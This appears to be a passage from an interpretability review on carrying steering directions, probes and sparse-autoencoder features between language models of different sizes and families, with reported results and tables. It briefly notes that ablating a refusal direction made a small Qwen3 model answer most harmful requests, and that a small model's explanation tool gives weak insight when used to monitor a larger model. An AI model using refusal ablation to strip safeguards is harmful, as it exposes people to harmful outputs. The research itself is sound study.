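In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) carried a direction across the widest gap in model size, from Qwen3 1.7B to three larger models. Reasoning models often check their work repeatedly before answering, and the direction was meant to make them skip checks.

To find it, Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder on the 1.7B model. One part of the autoencoder writes a text explanation of an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. In one solution to a competition problem, he found 35 paragraph breaks where the next paragraph opened with a word of doubt, such as "Wait". At each break, he replaced the explanation's prediction of what came next with a prediction that the solution would continue. He then rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations and averaged the differences over the 35 breaks.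 While a model reasoned, he added the resulting direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

The table shows the results on 400 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on 128 harder problems. Strength is given as a fraction of the residual norm. The two largest models are mixtures of experts, which use about 3 billion and 22 billion parameters per token.

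| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH (points) | Accuracy change, harder problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The savings are similar partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each larger model on separate questions, choosing the one that brought the saving closest to the 1.7B model's without too much loss of accuracy. The table therefore can't show whether the direction's effect grows or shrinks with scale. It does show that a workable strength exists at every size, even for a model with 138 times as many parameters as the source. The range of workable strengths may be narrow, since the 235B model reached the token limit in 39% of its answers at a strength of 2.

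The small accuracy losses on MATH are also less reassuring than they seem, because the three larger models already answered at least 97.8% of the questions correctly. Accuracy on the harder problems fell at every model size, perhaps because more of the checks were necessary.

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. How much of the direction's effect survived the transfer is less clear, because Vitenko trained no explanation tool for the larger models and so had no native version of the direction for comparison. The closest substitute is a simpler direction, the difference between average activations before ordinary paragraphs and before those that begin with "Wait". It saved 26.7% of tokens when computed in the 8B model and 22.0%, about four fifths as much, when carried over from the 1.7B model.

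The explanation tool transferred much less well. Vitenko mapped the larger models' activations into the 1.7B model's space, passed them through the tool and mapped the results back. The rebuilt activations explained 0.334 of the variance for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B, compared with 0.632 when the tool was applied to the 1.7B model's own activations.

The maps seem to account for at least as much of this loss as the text step, although Vitenko attributes most of it to the text step. With the tool left out, mapping the 8B model's activations there and back kept 0.584 of the variance, so the maps alone lost 0.416. The text step lost a further 0.250. For the 30B model, the maps lost 0.314 and the text step lost 0.300.

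The text explanations also missed most of what was specific to the larger models. Vitenko compared cases where the 1.7B model and a larger one read the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The explanations reflected this difference only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. Someone monitoring a large model with a small model's tool would learn mainly about the text and little about how the large model would respond to it.

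Steering can still work because the map has to be accurate along only one direction, whereas rebuilding an activation requires accuracy along all the important ones.

### Why a shared direction need not mean a shared mechanism

Like any successful steering test, a successful transfer shows that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that it is the only direction that can. It therefore can't distinguish a feature that is still a single direction in the large model from one that has spread across several.

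Ablation could test whether a large model depends on a direction mapped from a small one. A researcher could map a refusal direction from Qwen3 1.7B to the 14B model, remove it there and compare the effect with that of removing the 14B model's own direction. In Winninger's experiments, removing a single direction found in the model itself made the 1.7B model answer most harmful requests but had little effect on the 14B model. If removing the mapped direction from the 14B model also had little effect, while adding it still caused refusals, the direction would have kept its meaning, but the 14B model would not depend on it the way the 1.7B model does.

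Two models can also respond to the same direction for different reasons. Adding the direction for shorter reasoning might change how a large model evaluates its own answer, or it might only make words such as "Therefore" more likely at the start of a paragraph. Either change would reduce the number of tokens. Experiments by Shih and colleagues showed that random directions are a weak control for this. A stricter test would send other meaningful directions, such as one for a more formal style, through the same map.

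### Matching latents between models

Comparing many features at once avoids relying on a few chosen directions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each latent in one model's sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the latent in another model's SAE whose activity on the same tokens was most closely correlated with its own. They then tested whether latents whose directions lie close together in one model have partners that also lie close together in the other.

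Two measures compare the sets of directions from the two models. SVCCA finds the linear combinations of coordinates that correlate most strongly between the sets and averages their correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is stricter and checks whether the distances between latents have the same order in both models. For the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, but still far above its random baseline of 0.0004.

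The gap between the two scores could mean that the spaces match only after some stretching, which an affine map allows but a rotation doesn't. Noise may also explain part of the gap, because most latent directions in a wide residual stream are nearly at right angles to one another. The distances between them are therefore almost equal, and small errors can easily change their order.

The scores describe only the latents that matched well. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. In most comparisons, this left about 20% of the pairs. The other 80% may not be unique to one model, since two SAEs trained on the same model can also differ in most of their latents. The text sample was also small. For Gemma, it had 22,500 tokens, so a latent active once in 10,000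 tokens would appear about twice. Many rare latents may therefore have had a match that the method could not find.

### Between model families

All of these tests compare models from the same or closely related families, which makes transfer easier because the models share a tokenizer, much of their training text, and sometimes a teacher model. Google trained both Gemma 2 2B and 9B to match a larger model's predictions, which could make their activations more alike than those of independently trained models. Qwen3 1.7B learned its assistant behaviour by imitating larger models, so its tendency to check its work may have come from them.

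In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested transfer between chat models from three families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on the last token of each text, so the tokenizers didn't have to match.

They first showed that the best probe and the best steering vector differ even within one model. They compared directions of the form

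w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, and a very large λ gives back the difference of means. Suppose a concept shifts two coordinates equally, and their variances are 1 and 9. At λ = 5, the average variance, the weights are 1/6 and 1/14, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. At λ = 50, the ratio is 1.2 to 1.

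For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, probes worked best with λ near the average variance, while steering worked best with λ 10 to 316 times that value. To compare the vectors fairly, Sadeghi and Becker scaled each one until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. At that strength, the best probe for truthfulness had 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

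Probes also transferred better than steering vectors. Across the six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, mapped probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probe's above-chance AUC. Mapped difference-of-means vectors kept 44 to 93% of the native steering effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The gap was wider for a third direction, which marks questions a model can't answer. Mapped probes for it kept 89 to 96% of the native above-chance AUC, but mapped steering vectors kept only 30 to 79% of the native effect in turning uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know".

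AUC exaggerates the difference for truthfulness and sentiment because the native probes scored almost perfectly. On a scale without that ceiling, the mapped probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. Under Sadeghi and Becker's preset criteria, nine cases were inconclusive. Some of the loss probably comes from the maps, which fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text. Still, a study that transferred only probes would probably overestimate how well steering transfers.

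Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues, who relied mainly on a nonlinear map, reported mixed or negative results with affine transfer.

For single words, transfer between families works well even when the map is restricted to a rotation. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) gave each word the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it, at the current position or later. They fitted rotations between models of similar size from five families on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they compared how mapped vectors and the target model's own vectors affected 2,499 other words. The two sets of effects had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.78 for the best linear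 map.

They also measured how similarly 23 models, from 160 million to 32 billion parameters, arrange 1,456 words. On a measure where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from rotation and scale, late layers of models from different families averaged 0.78. The models' final word vectors alone scored 0.64, so a large part of the agreement doesn't depend on the layers in between. Similarity rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off.

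If the same holds for behaviours such as refusal, a 1-billion-parameter model should be almost as good a source of directions as a much larger one, while a 160-million-parameter model should be clearly worse. Murphy and Brostow carried directions only between language models of similar size, so they did not test this. A researcher could test it by carrying directions for the same behaviours from the 160M, 410M, 1B and 2.8B Pythia models to the 12B model and comparing each with the 12B model's own.
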